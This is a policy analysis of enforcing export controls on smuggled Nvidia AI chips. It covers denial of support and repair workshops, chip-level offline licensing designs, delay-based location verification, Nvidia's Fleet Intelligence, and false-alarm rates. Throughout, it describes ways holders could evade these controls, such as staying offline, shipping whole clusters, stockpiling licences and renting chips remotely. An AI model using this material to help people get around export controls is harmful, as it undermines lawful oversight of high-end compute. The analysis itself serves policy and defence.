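| Repair, warranty and support | Replacement chips, spare parts, advice | When something breaks | Small at first, growing with age |

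So even with a perfect list of serial numbers, Nvidia could not slow this cluster's 1,000 chips, which would run at full speed until they began to fail.

Connecting the cluster to the internet would not by itself change much. Nvidia says its GPUs have no feature for disabling them remotely, and the monitoring agent is present only if the operator installs it. The main risk to the operator would be an automatic update that fetched a restrictive driver, but the operator can turn these updates off.

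An operator who needs new software may have to install a new driver, which would give Nvidia more opportunity to restrict the chips. A new open-weight model is mostly numbers, with some code, and will often run on the existing driver. A new version of PyTorch, however, may need a newer version of CUDA, which may need a newer driver. The operator could bring that driver in on a disk, like everything else. Nvidia has not announced a driver that rejects diverted chips, so the cluster would probably run at full speed with the new one.

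If Nvidia did release such a driver, the operator would have to choose between new software and unrestricted chips. A capable engineering team could adapt some new software to the old driver. This would probably take little time in the first year and more as the old driver fell further behind. The restriction would therefore take effect slowly, while the H100s aged and lost value.

Confidential computing, which the H100 supports, would make the operator more dependent on Nvidia. It processes data inside a hardware-protected area, so that even the people who run the machine cannot read the data. Its main use is to let someone trust a computer that belongs to somebody else. For example, a hospital might send patient records only to a chip that passes attestation, or a software company might encrypt its AI model and release the key only to such a chip.

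If Nvidia revoked the 1,000 chips' certificates, the operator would lose any confidential computing customers who checked with Nvidia, and keeping old software would not bring them back. Offering confidential computing would also require the operator to send signed evidence outside the building, so the cluster could not remain fully isolated. Customers in China might agree to check the signatures against saved copies of Nvidia's certificates and ignore the revocation, in which case the operator would keep their business. A laboratory training its own models on its own machines would lose nothing, because it does not need confidential computing.

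### Denial by neglect

Nvidia already follows the policy in the last row of the table, leaving diverted chips running but refusing to support them. In July 2026 a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diverted products would have "no service, support, or updates" (*Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*). The policy requires no new circuits, and a mistake does less harm than a mistaken shutdown because an honest customer would still have working chips. Nvidia can't easily withhold updates as long as anyone can download the drivers, so refusing service and support matters more.

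The best evidence that restricted Nvidia chips can be used without the company's support comes from BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report that also quotes Nvidia calling such use "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". US rules prevent Nvidia from repairing restricted products in China, but about a dozen small companies were doing so by July 2025, according to two of them in Shenzhen. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other could handle up to 200 a month. They tested software, fixed fans and circuit boards, diagnosed memory faults and replaced broken parts.

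These companies' prices allow a rough estimate of repair costs. The larger company charged about $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, and industry sources said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs one. At that rate, the 1,000-chip cluster would need 200 to 500 repairs a year, costing between $280,000 and $1.4 million. The cluster itself would have cost $15 million to $18 million at the prices implied by the two largest smuggling cases, so repairs would add roughly 2% to 9% of the purchase price each year. The other company charged about 10% of a chip's original price per repair, which would add 2% to 5% a year.

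This leaves out some costs. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years, but the holder of a smuggled chip that is beyond repair must buy another at grey-market prices. A server may also stand idle while one of its chips is being repaired, and a failure can interrupt a training run that uses the whole cluster, so a sensible operator would buy spares. Even if all this doubled the cost of repairs, most clusters would probably still be worth running, given that buyers have paid well above the manufacturer's price for the chips.

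Repair capacity could be a bigger problem than the fees. Together the two companies could fix at most 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. If each chip needs a repair every two to five years, that would be enough to maintain 17,000 to 42,000 chips. About ten other companies also repaired chips, and the trade was growing quickly, but hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips will need repairs as they age. Some of the demand comes from A100s that Chinese companies bought lawfully before the 2022 ban and that Nvidia can no longer repair in China. If workshops could not keep up, owners would have to wait or take apart working sections of their clusters for spares.

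The policy has not stopped people from buying smuggled chips. In May 2026 Jensen Huang was still saying that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, according to Tom's Hardware. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". The lack of support may have deterred some buyers, though nobody can count them. Those who did buy must have expected to manage without Nvidia's help.

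Tom's Hardware says that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained on "potentially smuggled" Blackwell chips, but the article does not give the evidence. If the report is right and the chips were smuggled, a company can train a model close to the frontier on chips whose maker will not service them.

The repair figures mostly concern H100s and A100s, so they may understate the harm from neglect for newer machines. Nvidia now sells some Blackwell chips in liquid-cooled racks that link 72 GPUs into one system, which a small workshop would probably find much harder to diagnose than a single board. Buyers could avoid most of that difficulty by choosing eight-chip B200 servers, which were already on sale in China in July 2025 for more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000) each.

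## How would a chip that needs a licence to run work?

Nvidia cannot slow a disconnected cluster because the chips need nothing from outside to keep running. Offline licensing would require each chip to keep receiving new licences to run at full capacity. Such a licence is a small file that the chip reads, and is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller.

Two groups put the idea forward for AI chips in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed "operating licenses" that a dedicated security module on the chip would check. The module would stop the chip from operating if its firmware was out of date or its licence had lapsed. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, divided their version into licences, meters and throttling actions (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms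 for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). The meter counts how much the chip has done, and the throttling action is what happens to the chip when its licence runs out.

Both reports surveyed the idea broadly. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes the simplest detailed version he could work out, which a chip company might deliver as a firmware update within a year.

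### From request to expiry

Petrie's design relies on features that many chips already have. The chip must refuse firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, as well as older versions that lack the licence check. It also needs an identity number and some permanent memory, neither of which the holder can alter.

The licence contains one chip's identity number, the licence's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second, close to an H100's top speed, would use that up in just under six days. A 30-day licence would need about 5.2 × 10^15 cycles.

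The regulator signs each licence with a secret key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The chip's holder cannot replace the public key, because that would alter the firmware and the chip would not start.

The whole process runs as follows:

1. The owner collects the chips' identity numbers and sends them to the regulator, along with any details the regulator wants about the owner, the location or the intended use.
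2. If the regulator is satisfied that the owner may use the chips, it creates and signs a licence for each one.
3. The manufacturer's servers pass the licences on to the owner. For a data centre with no internet connection, the owner can apply by email and bring the files in on a disk.
4. When a chip starts, it verifies its firmware and then looks for a stored licence. It accepts the licence only if the signature is valid, the identity number is its own, the allowance is plausible and the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
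5. The chip permanently records the licence number and then adds the cycles to its allowance.
6. The chip works normally while its allowance counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

In step 5, the chip records the number before it adds the cycles. If it added the cycles first, someone could cut the power before it recorded the number and then use the same licence again.

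Petrie would let manufacturers distribute licences but not decide who gets them, because a company might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal.

These checks prevent the obvious ways of cheating. If a holder edits a 30-day licence to allow 300 days, the signature no longer matches. A copied licence fails on any other chip because the identity number is wrong, and on the original chip because the licence number is no longer new.

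### Keeping old licences from working twice

The check on licence numbers works only if the chip's holder can't restore an earlier version of the record of the highest number used. If the chip keeps that record in ordinary flash memory, the holder could copy the memory, use a licence, and then restore the copy. The chip would have no record of the licence and would accept it again. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the restored copy would also have a valid signature.

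Petrie suggests that the chip could mark each licence as used by blowing a one-way fuse, the same kind that supports rollback protection. But Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, and each licence would use up at least one. At one bit per licence, a chip running continuously for five years on 30-day licences would need 61 bits.

Servers also restart for repairs and updates, and in Petrie's design a chip loses its remaining allowance whenever it powers off. A chip with 100 spare bits that was restarted every week would run out of bits in under two years and could then accept no more licences. Petrie proposes saving space by making each licence last longer, but the chip would still need a new one after every restart.

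He also offers an alternative that needs no permanent record. At start-up the chip generates a new random number, called a nonce, and the owner sends it to the regulator. The regulator signs a reply that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old reply, as in attestation. The drawback is that every restart requires an exchange with the regulator, even in a data centre that is otherwise sealed off, so an outage at the licensing office could leave honest owners waiting.

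### Building the check into the circuits

The random-number method is central to a later, much more ambitious design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the licence check from the firmware into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. An attacker would then have to defeat most of these blocks, rather than a single check, without damaging the circuits around them.

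Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing packets of data left or right. It has its own random-number generator, its own copy of the issuer's public key fixed in the circuit, and its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. At zero, the block stops performing its operation correctly and the chip's calculations go wrong.

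The blocks take up little room on the chip. Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors for each, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Communication is a bigger burden, because every block needs its own licence. Petrie estimates that a chip must send out around 10 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal, but at 16 bytes per number that covers only about 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes, and a cluster of 10,000 such chips would send 1.6 gigabytes. A network can easily carry that much, but the manager of a sealed data centre may be wary of letting it out, because random numbers look just like encrypted data. Petrie acknowledges that owners may worry about secrets leaking out this way.

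The issuer would also have to sign a large number of licences. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, and two licences per block per day. That comes to 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Ordinary servers could probably sign that fast, but Petrie also wants the issuer to keep its keys in specially protected hardware and suggests that several parties approve their use. These safeguards would make it harder to sign at that rate.

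New circuits could also solve the shortage of fuse space. Petrie describes one for owners or governments that don't trust random-number generators. It counts its licences using about 2,000 bits that can each be changed only once, enough for a new licence every day for five years.

### Time or work

A licence can expire on a set date or after a certain amount of use. A date is easier for customers and officials to understand, and the licence would expire even if a smuggled chip sat unused in a warehouse. But the chip would need a clock that the holder could not reset and that kept running while the server was unplugged. A trusted time signal from outside could replace the clock, but a disconnected chip could not receive it.

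Petrie chose to count clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. A chip also tends to have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them for signs of tampering. A holder who slowed the chip down would make the licence last more days but would get about the same total work from the chip.

O'Gara and colleagues list several other things that a meter could count, many of which modern chips already track. The main choices differ like this:

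| What the licence limits | What the chip needs | Does an unplugged chip use it up? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | A clock the holder cannot reset | Yes | The clock needs power at all times |
| Clock cycles | A cycle counter | No | Light and heavy use can cost much the same |
| Arithmetic operations | Counters on the arithmetic units | No | The meter must cover every useful kind of arithmetic |
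| Data sent between chips | Counters on the links | No | Jobs that fit on one chip escape the limit |
| Energy | A power meter | No | Some energy goes on things other than computing |

Counting arithmetic comes closest of these to measuring AI work, but chips have separate units for different kinds of numbers. A licence that counted only high-precision arithmetic would miss a model that uses faster, less precise calculations. Counting several things at once would close some of these gaps and make tampering easier to notice.

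Export controls don't seem to need the extra precision. The regulator wants to know whether the holder may use the chip at all, and counting cycles is enough for that. Finer meters would matter more under a different policy, in which a government wanted to allow small jobs but prevent large training runs.

### Start-up, speed or links

Besides how the chip measures use, designers must choose what it does when its licence expires. The bluntest option is for the chip to refuse to start, as in the bill Foster described in 2025. Chips already do this when their firmware lacks a valid signature, so much of the mechanism exists. But a check only at start-up would not affect a chip that was already running, and a careful operator might avoid restarting for months. Petrie's firmware therefore also checks when the allowance reaches zero. It still lets an unlicensed chip start far enough to report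 the problem and accept a new licence.

RAND's version would instead slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its computing performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). An honest owner whose licence renewal was late could presumably still test the machine and save some work, but the chip would be almost useless to a smuggler's customer.

Ansari reports that RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock functions already built into their processors. The comparison shows that a large chip company can sell hardware that checks for licences, but it is weaker evidence that such a check would survive a determined attack. An Intel customer who doesn't pay still has a working processor, just without the extra functions. Someone with an unlicensed AI chip would gain 99% of its performance by defeating the check, and would have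 no relationship with the vendor to lose.

The remaining option is to leave each chip at full speed and restrict the links between chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Ansari mentions a proposed outside limit of 1 gigabyte a second, from a BIS request for comment. For comparison, an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with the other chips in its server.

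The alternative is an adjustable cap on how many chips can work together. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and works with no more than a set number. A regulator could raise or lower that number. For example, a licence could allow clusters of 10,000 chips, and the cap could drop to eight when the licence expired.

A cap of eight chips would split a 10,000-chip cluster into 1,250 separate servers. Each server could still run any model that fitted in its memory, so the cap might hardly affect a company that wanted the chips to answer customers' questions rather than to train a large model.

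Training may also become less dependent on fast links. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. The largest models are far bigger, so link limits would still hinder their developers. But better methods for training over slow connections would weaken a link limit much more than a speed limit, since a chip held to 1% of its normal speed is slow wherever it is.

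Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so a scheme that lets chips link only to a fixed set of others must allow the owner to install replacements without letting in unauthorized chips. Ansari rates chip-level link limits "speculative", the lowest of four readiness categories, and puts licence-based off-switches one category higher.

### 10,000 diverted chips

Suppose a company in Southeast Asia buys 10,000 H100s with 30-day licences and diverts the chips to China when the licences have 20 days left. The issuer finds out and sends no more licences.

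If the chips keep their remaining allowance during the journey, the owner gets 20 days of full use from 10,000 chips, or 200,000 chip-days. When the allowance expires, the chips slow to 1% of their normal speed, and the whole cluster does about as much computing as 100 normal chips. The slowed cluster would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to match what it did in the first 20. The owner would have to house and maintain 10,000 chips to get the output of 100, so most owners would presumably switch them off.

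With a 180-day licence and the same diversion on day ten, the holder gets 170 days of full use, or 1.7 million chip-days. After that, the cluster again has the computing power of 100 chips.

These amounts of computing are close to or above the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100 in training, the 30-day licence leaves the holder about 7 × 10^24 operations, somewhat short of the threshold. The 180-day licence leaves about 6 × 10^25, almost six times the threshold. At 1% speed, the cluster would take about eight years to reach it.

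All this assumes that the allowance survives the journey, but in both of Petrie's designs it does not. Smugglers have to unplug a server to ship it, and the chips lose whatever remains of their allowance when the power goes off. A calendar licence falls somewhere in between, because it keeps running down in transit. If the trip takes ten days, the results are:

| Type of licence | Full-speed use in China, 30-day licence | Full-speed use in China, 180-day licence | After expiry, at 1% speed |
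|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based, allowance survives power-off | 200,000 chip-days | 1.7 million chip-days | About 100 chips |
| Calendar date | 100,000 chip-days | 1.6 million chip-days | About 100 chips |
| Use-based, allowance lost at power-off | None without another licence | None without another licence | About 100 chips |

The bottom row is less strict than it looks, because the firmware design lets an owner hold several unused licences in advance so that renewal doesn't interrupt work. It would also irritate honest owners, who would lose the allowance every time they restarted a server. A smuggler could ship the stored licence files along with the chips. Six 30-day licences would give the new holder up to 180 days, slightly more than the single 180-day licence gives in the example.

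The length of one licence therefore matters less than the total unused licence an owner holds. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, the regulator ask for attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. The random-number method is stricter, because a reply issued before shipment does not match the number the chip generates when it next starts.

If a data centre in Malaysia instead rents its chips over the network to a prohibited Chinese company, the chips stay plugged in and the company can use them for the full 20 or 170 days.

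The example also assumes that the issuer finds out about the diversion. The company that bought the chips could keep applying for licences in its own name and email the files to China. A buyer prepared to fake leases and servers, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, might well fake licence applications too. Licensing gives officials a way to act on diversion they know about, but they would have to detect it by other means.

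Shorter licences limit how long a smuggler can use a chip, but owners must renew them more often, so more renewals can fail. Petrie suggests that licences for his security blocks last several days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver licences another way.

### What exists already

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that any AI chip on sale uses offline licensing. Ansari's April 2026 survey of the field lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The closest public demonstration seems to date from November 2023, and it controlled an AI model rather than the chip the model ran on. According to Fist (2024), researchers at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorized use of the model.

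Many of the parts exist. Petrie's main evidence is a product brief in which Nvidia says that a version of the H100 has secure boot, code authentication and rollback protection. He infers that the chip also has some secure permanent memory, since rollback protection requires it. This is a reasonable inference from a short document, but he did not test a chip, and he says it is unclear how much of that memory is free.

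| Part of the scheme | In current chips? | What someone would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and rollback protection | Yes, on the H100 | A higher minimum version, to exclude firmware without the licence check |
| Device keys for attestation | Yes, on the H100 | Possibly extra fields for licence use and the minimum firmware version |
| Usage counters | Yes, on the H100 | Firmware to enforce a limit; probably new silicon to resist tampering |
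| Licence check and regulator's public key | No | New firmware |
| Record of used licences | Free space unknown | New firmware, or a fresh request at each start-up |
| Halting or slowing at expiry | No licence-based version | New firmware |
| Fully encrypted links between chips | Not on the H100 | New silicon |
| Thousands of embedded security blocks | No | New silicon |

The features that chips already have may not be secure enough for this purpose. Ansari points out that engineers designed the existing counters for debugging and that software can reach them through the firmware, so he considers them the weakest basis for a meter when the chip's holder is hostile. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly says that common on-chip security features would have to be "unusually secure", and that governments might need to replace chips that fell short.

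### How long it would take

Petrie guessed in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and that a sturdier version would take six. He thought that, in the best case, a company could deploy it to new and existing chips within 12 months. He warned that the development time is hard to estimate without details that chip companies don't publish.

Holders of existing chips would have to install the update themselves. Petrie suggests pressing lawful owners to do so by making it a condition of their warranty or of easy approval for future purchases, but neither condition would sway someone who already has smuggled chips. The firmware is more promising for chips that have not yet left the factory. The manufacturer could install it there and raise the minimum firmware version the chip accepts, so that the chip would need a licence from its first day with a customer, without a later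 update.

New chip designs take longer. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could build adequate hardware security in as little as 18 months, but might need up to four years. O'Gara and colleagues expected that major changes to chip designs could take several years to reach production. Petrie's 2025 paper adds that new chips then need time to displace old ones, and Ansari estimates that wide deployment would take a further four years.

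These figures rest on less evidence than the number of papers suggests. Petrie (2024) cites the report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the range of two to four years for hardware, and Ansari cites the same report for both development and deployment. None of these papers reports a detailed schedule from a chip company. If the estimate is right and work began in January 2027, hardened chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Their share of the smuggled supply could grow faster, because buyers of smuggled chips want new chip models.

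A regulator could ask for a weaker mechanism sooner. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposed that BIS allow larger exports to some countries without an individual licence if the chips have approved security features. His draft rule would begin accepting a throttling mechanism, such as a revocable operating licence, ten months after publication. That is close to Petrie's timetable for firmware but much too soon for new silicon. Burga says some of these features may need years of research to be secure, and he opposes requiring them in every exported chip before they are ready. He also would not rely on them to make exports to China safe, because a government with enough resources might get around them.

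CNAS likewise favoured introducing licensing in stages. First, a firmware update would add early licences to chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would show lasting evidence of tampering, which would help only where inspectors could visit. In the last stage, chips would resist tampering without inspections. Inspectors could not reach a chip smuggled into China, so it would need this last and slowest stage.

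## How would anyone know which chips to restrict?

A licence issuer that wants to cut off smuggled chips, or a vendor that wants to send them a stop command, would need a list of the chips' serial numbers or device keys. Errors on the list would stop machines that people own and use lawfully.

### Records, visits, declarations and tips

Sales records are the obvious place to start. They can identify a chip's first buyer, but that buyer may no longer have the chip, because Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a distributor or cloud company, which may sell again. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that chips reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Under Oath, Jensen Huang Says He Believes Nvidia Chips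 Are Being Smuggled* reports that he also said Nvidia would provide information about its shipments to help establish where chips went.

Sales records can also make the list too long. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers reached China, which is about a fifth of what Company-1 bought. An official who restricted everything Company-1 bought would be relying, for the rest, on the vaguer allegation that most of its orders went to China. Some of those servers might now belong to people who bought them in good faith.

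*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry. If owners had to report every resale to the registry, officials could at least find out who was last responsible for a missing chip.

An inspector can visit that owner, count the servers and read their serial numbers. But Burga, who proposed the conditional export rule, says in-person inspections "don't really happen", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Inspections that do happen can miss a lot. Huang told senators that servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and that Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". About a month earlier, he had defended his dealings with Megaspeed by saying Nvidia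 had studied its deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Both statements could be true if he meant that Nvidia had counted only installed chips.

Replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case would not fool an inspector who switched on each server and requested attestation from its chips.

Company declarations are easy to collect, but the people who know most about a diversion have the strongest reason to lie about it. A sworn declaration still commits the company to a list of chips and their locations, which inspectors can check and prosecutors can use if it is false.

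Tips and outside investigations usually identify companies and routes. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced routes into China that included university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS identified $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs on regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, and linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed. That link is a good reason to investigate Megaspeed, but it does not show which of the company's chips, if any, went to China.

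### Timing a chip's answer

Of these sources, only a signal from the chip itself could cheaply test many chips every month. GPS would be a poor choice because its signals often can't get through data-centre walls and are fairly easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. The leading alternative, delay-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

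The method depends on the speed of light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A test would work roughly like this:

1. The vendor records the public key of each chip, and the exporter records where the chip should be.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
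3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
5. The verifier halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by 200 km per millisecond. The result is the greatest distance the chip can be from the landmark.
6. The landmark repeats the test several times and keeps the shortest result, because network traffic can only make an answer slower. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all their circles.

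If the round trip takes 10 ms, a signal travelling through fibre has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It is usually much closer, since cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Radio links can be up to 50% faster than fibre, so a verifier worried about them would allow 300 km per millisecond, which would widen the limit to 1,500 km.

Suppose a chip is authorized for export to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from it in 3 ms. The chip must then be within 300 km of Singapore, and no part of China is that close. If smugglers move the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, an answer over fibre will take at least 26 ms. The new holder can make the chip appear further from Singapore by delaying the answer, but can't make it appear closer, because that would require the signal to travel faster.

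The signature prevents another computer in Malaysia from answering in the chip's place. That computer could forward the question to Shenzhen and wait for the signed answer, but the trip would still take 26 ms. This protection fails if someone copies the key out of the chip.

If the chip does the timing instead, the landmarks must be authenticated too. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security circuits, told Semiconductor Engineering that the operator of a private data centre could impersonate Google's servers. A chip on another continent might then appear to be only 5 ms away from them.

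The method needs to be more precise near China's border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so if a chip responded to a landmark there in 3 ms, the circle of its possible locations would include part of southern China. To rule out China, the verifier would need a response in under about 1.4 ms, or another landmark whose circle excluded that area.

### What the timing cannot show

A fast response proves that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow one could come from either a distant chip or a nearby chip with a congested connection. If congestion makes chips in a Malaysian data centre take 30 ms to respond to a landmark in Singapore, they could be anywhere within 3,000 km, an area that includes Malaysia and much of southern China. At 200 ms the limit is 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference, so the chips could be anywhere on the planet. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators treat such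 a wide area as a possible sign of tampering. It would justify an investigation, but it is weak evidence for shutting down a chip.

A chip that doesn't answer may be in storage, under repair, or in a data centre with no outside connection. It may also have been smuggled to Shenzhen, where its holder has every reason to keep it offline. A round of tests therefore produces a list of chips not confirmed to be in the right place, and some of them will be there legitimately.

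Chips could also monitor one another. Mark Tehranipoor, an engineering professor and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering a system that pings its neighbours and detects if one of them is removed. He acknowledged that moving the whole group together could get around this. A smuggler who ships complete clusters could therefore evade the check without extra effort.

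Timing also doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. Burga sees this as an advantage for customers' privacy, but a chip in Malaysia would pass every test while a Chinese company rented it over the network. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, describes reports of Chinese developers using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. To find violations of the November 2026 rule on remote access, officials would need the cloud companies' customer records.

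### Demonstrations and costs

The method has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, one of them used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) cites these demonstrations in support of the Chip Security Act. The demonstrations suggest that existing chips can give the signed answers and that rented servers can act as landmarks, but they are much weaker evidence that the method would work across a large network of chips whose holders are trying to cheat.

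The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). After the demonstrations, "infeasible" seems too strong for the basic measurement, though its use against smugglers is still untested.

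Estimates of the cost differ. IAPS estimated that setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. But Transformer also attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that price, $1 million would pay for ten landmarks for four years, which might be enough for a small network around the main smuggling routes but not for worldwide coverage. Even $12.5 million is about 2.5% of the value of the servers that prosecutors say reached China from Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025.

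According to Infobae's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that pings (signals exchanged with the chip) were a cheaper way to meet the Chip Security Act's location requirement than inspections or company declarations. According to the magazine, pings are also the hardest option to evade. Pings are plausibly cheaper because, once the software and landmarks exist, testing another chip costs almost nothing, while inspecting another data centre means sending people there.

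Somebody would still have to investigate the chips that failed the test, and much of that work would fall to BIS, which AI Frontiers calls "sorely underfunded". False alarms would add to that work, so a cheap test that produced many of them would save less money.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that estimates a chip's location from network delay, the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's own servers, as TRT World reported when the feature was still unreleased. Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could identify the country a chip was in, according to Infobae, but would not say whether it would help against smuggling.

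Reporting chips' locations is a small part of what the tool, Fleet Intelligence, does. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), the tool is free and became generally available in May 2026, and it mainly shows data-centre operators how busy their chips are, how much power they use and which are developing faults. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, argued that a voluntary tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

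Nvidia has since made enrolment less voluntary. By early November it required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarises. Companies that refuse would miss out on the preferred access to scarce chips that partners get.

The wider requirement of 30 November covers certain "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, outside the United States. They must use the tool to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit.

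This could make a scheme like the one alleged in the Super Micro case harder to hide. Replica servers could not run the monitoring software, and real servers in China would respond to Nvidia's nearest landmark too slowly. But the buyer could say for months that the missing servers were still in boxes, and the rule would not cover a buyer that was not a neocloud. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. If that is still true under the new requirement, Nvidia will learn where many chips are only during audits.

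In prepared testimony for the Senate that week, Huang presented the tool as a way to help detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. *Jensen Huang priznal uhajanje čipov Nvidie na Kitajsko*, a Slovenian news article based on AFP and the BBC, reports that he also said Nvidia would use new technology to track chips in its customers' products and in those of their customers. But he told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

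In October, Nvidia described the known diversion of chips as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae. At the closed House session on 1 December, Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had gone to China in breach of the rules, but did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's, according to Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who took part (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

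The KIOS and Korea Times reports on the Senate hearing do not mention any discussion of disabling chips. The House committees plan to release a transcript of their session, which may cover the subject. There is still no sign that Nvidia has changed its position against kill switches.

### How often would the test accuse the wrong owner?

Suppose a regulator tests 1 million exported chips, of which smugglers have diverted 30,000, or 3%. If the test flags 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags only 1% of the lawful ones, it flags 27,000 diverted chips and 9,700 lawful ones. About 26% of the flagged chips are therefore lawful, because lawful chips outnumber diverted ones by about 32 to 1.

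These rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones for a large network. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Share of chips diverted | Lawful chips wrongly flagged | Diverted chips flagged | Lawful chips flagged | Lawful share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 27,000 | 970 | 3.5% |

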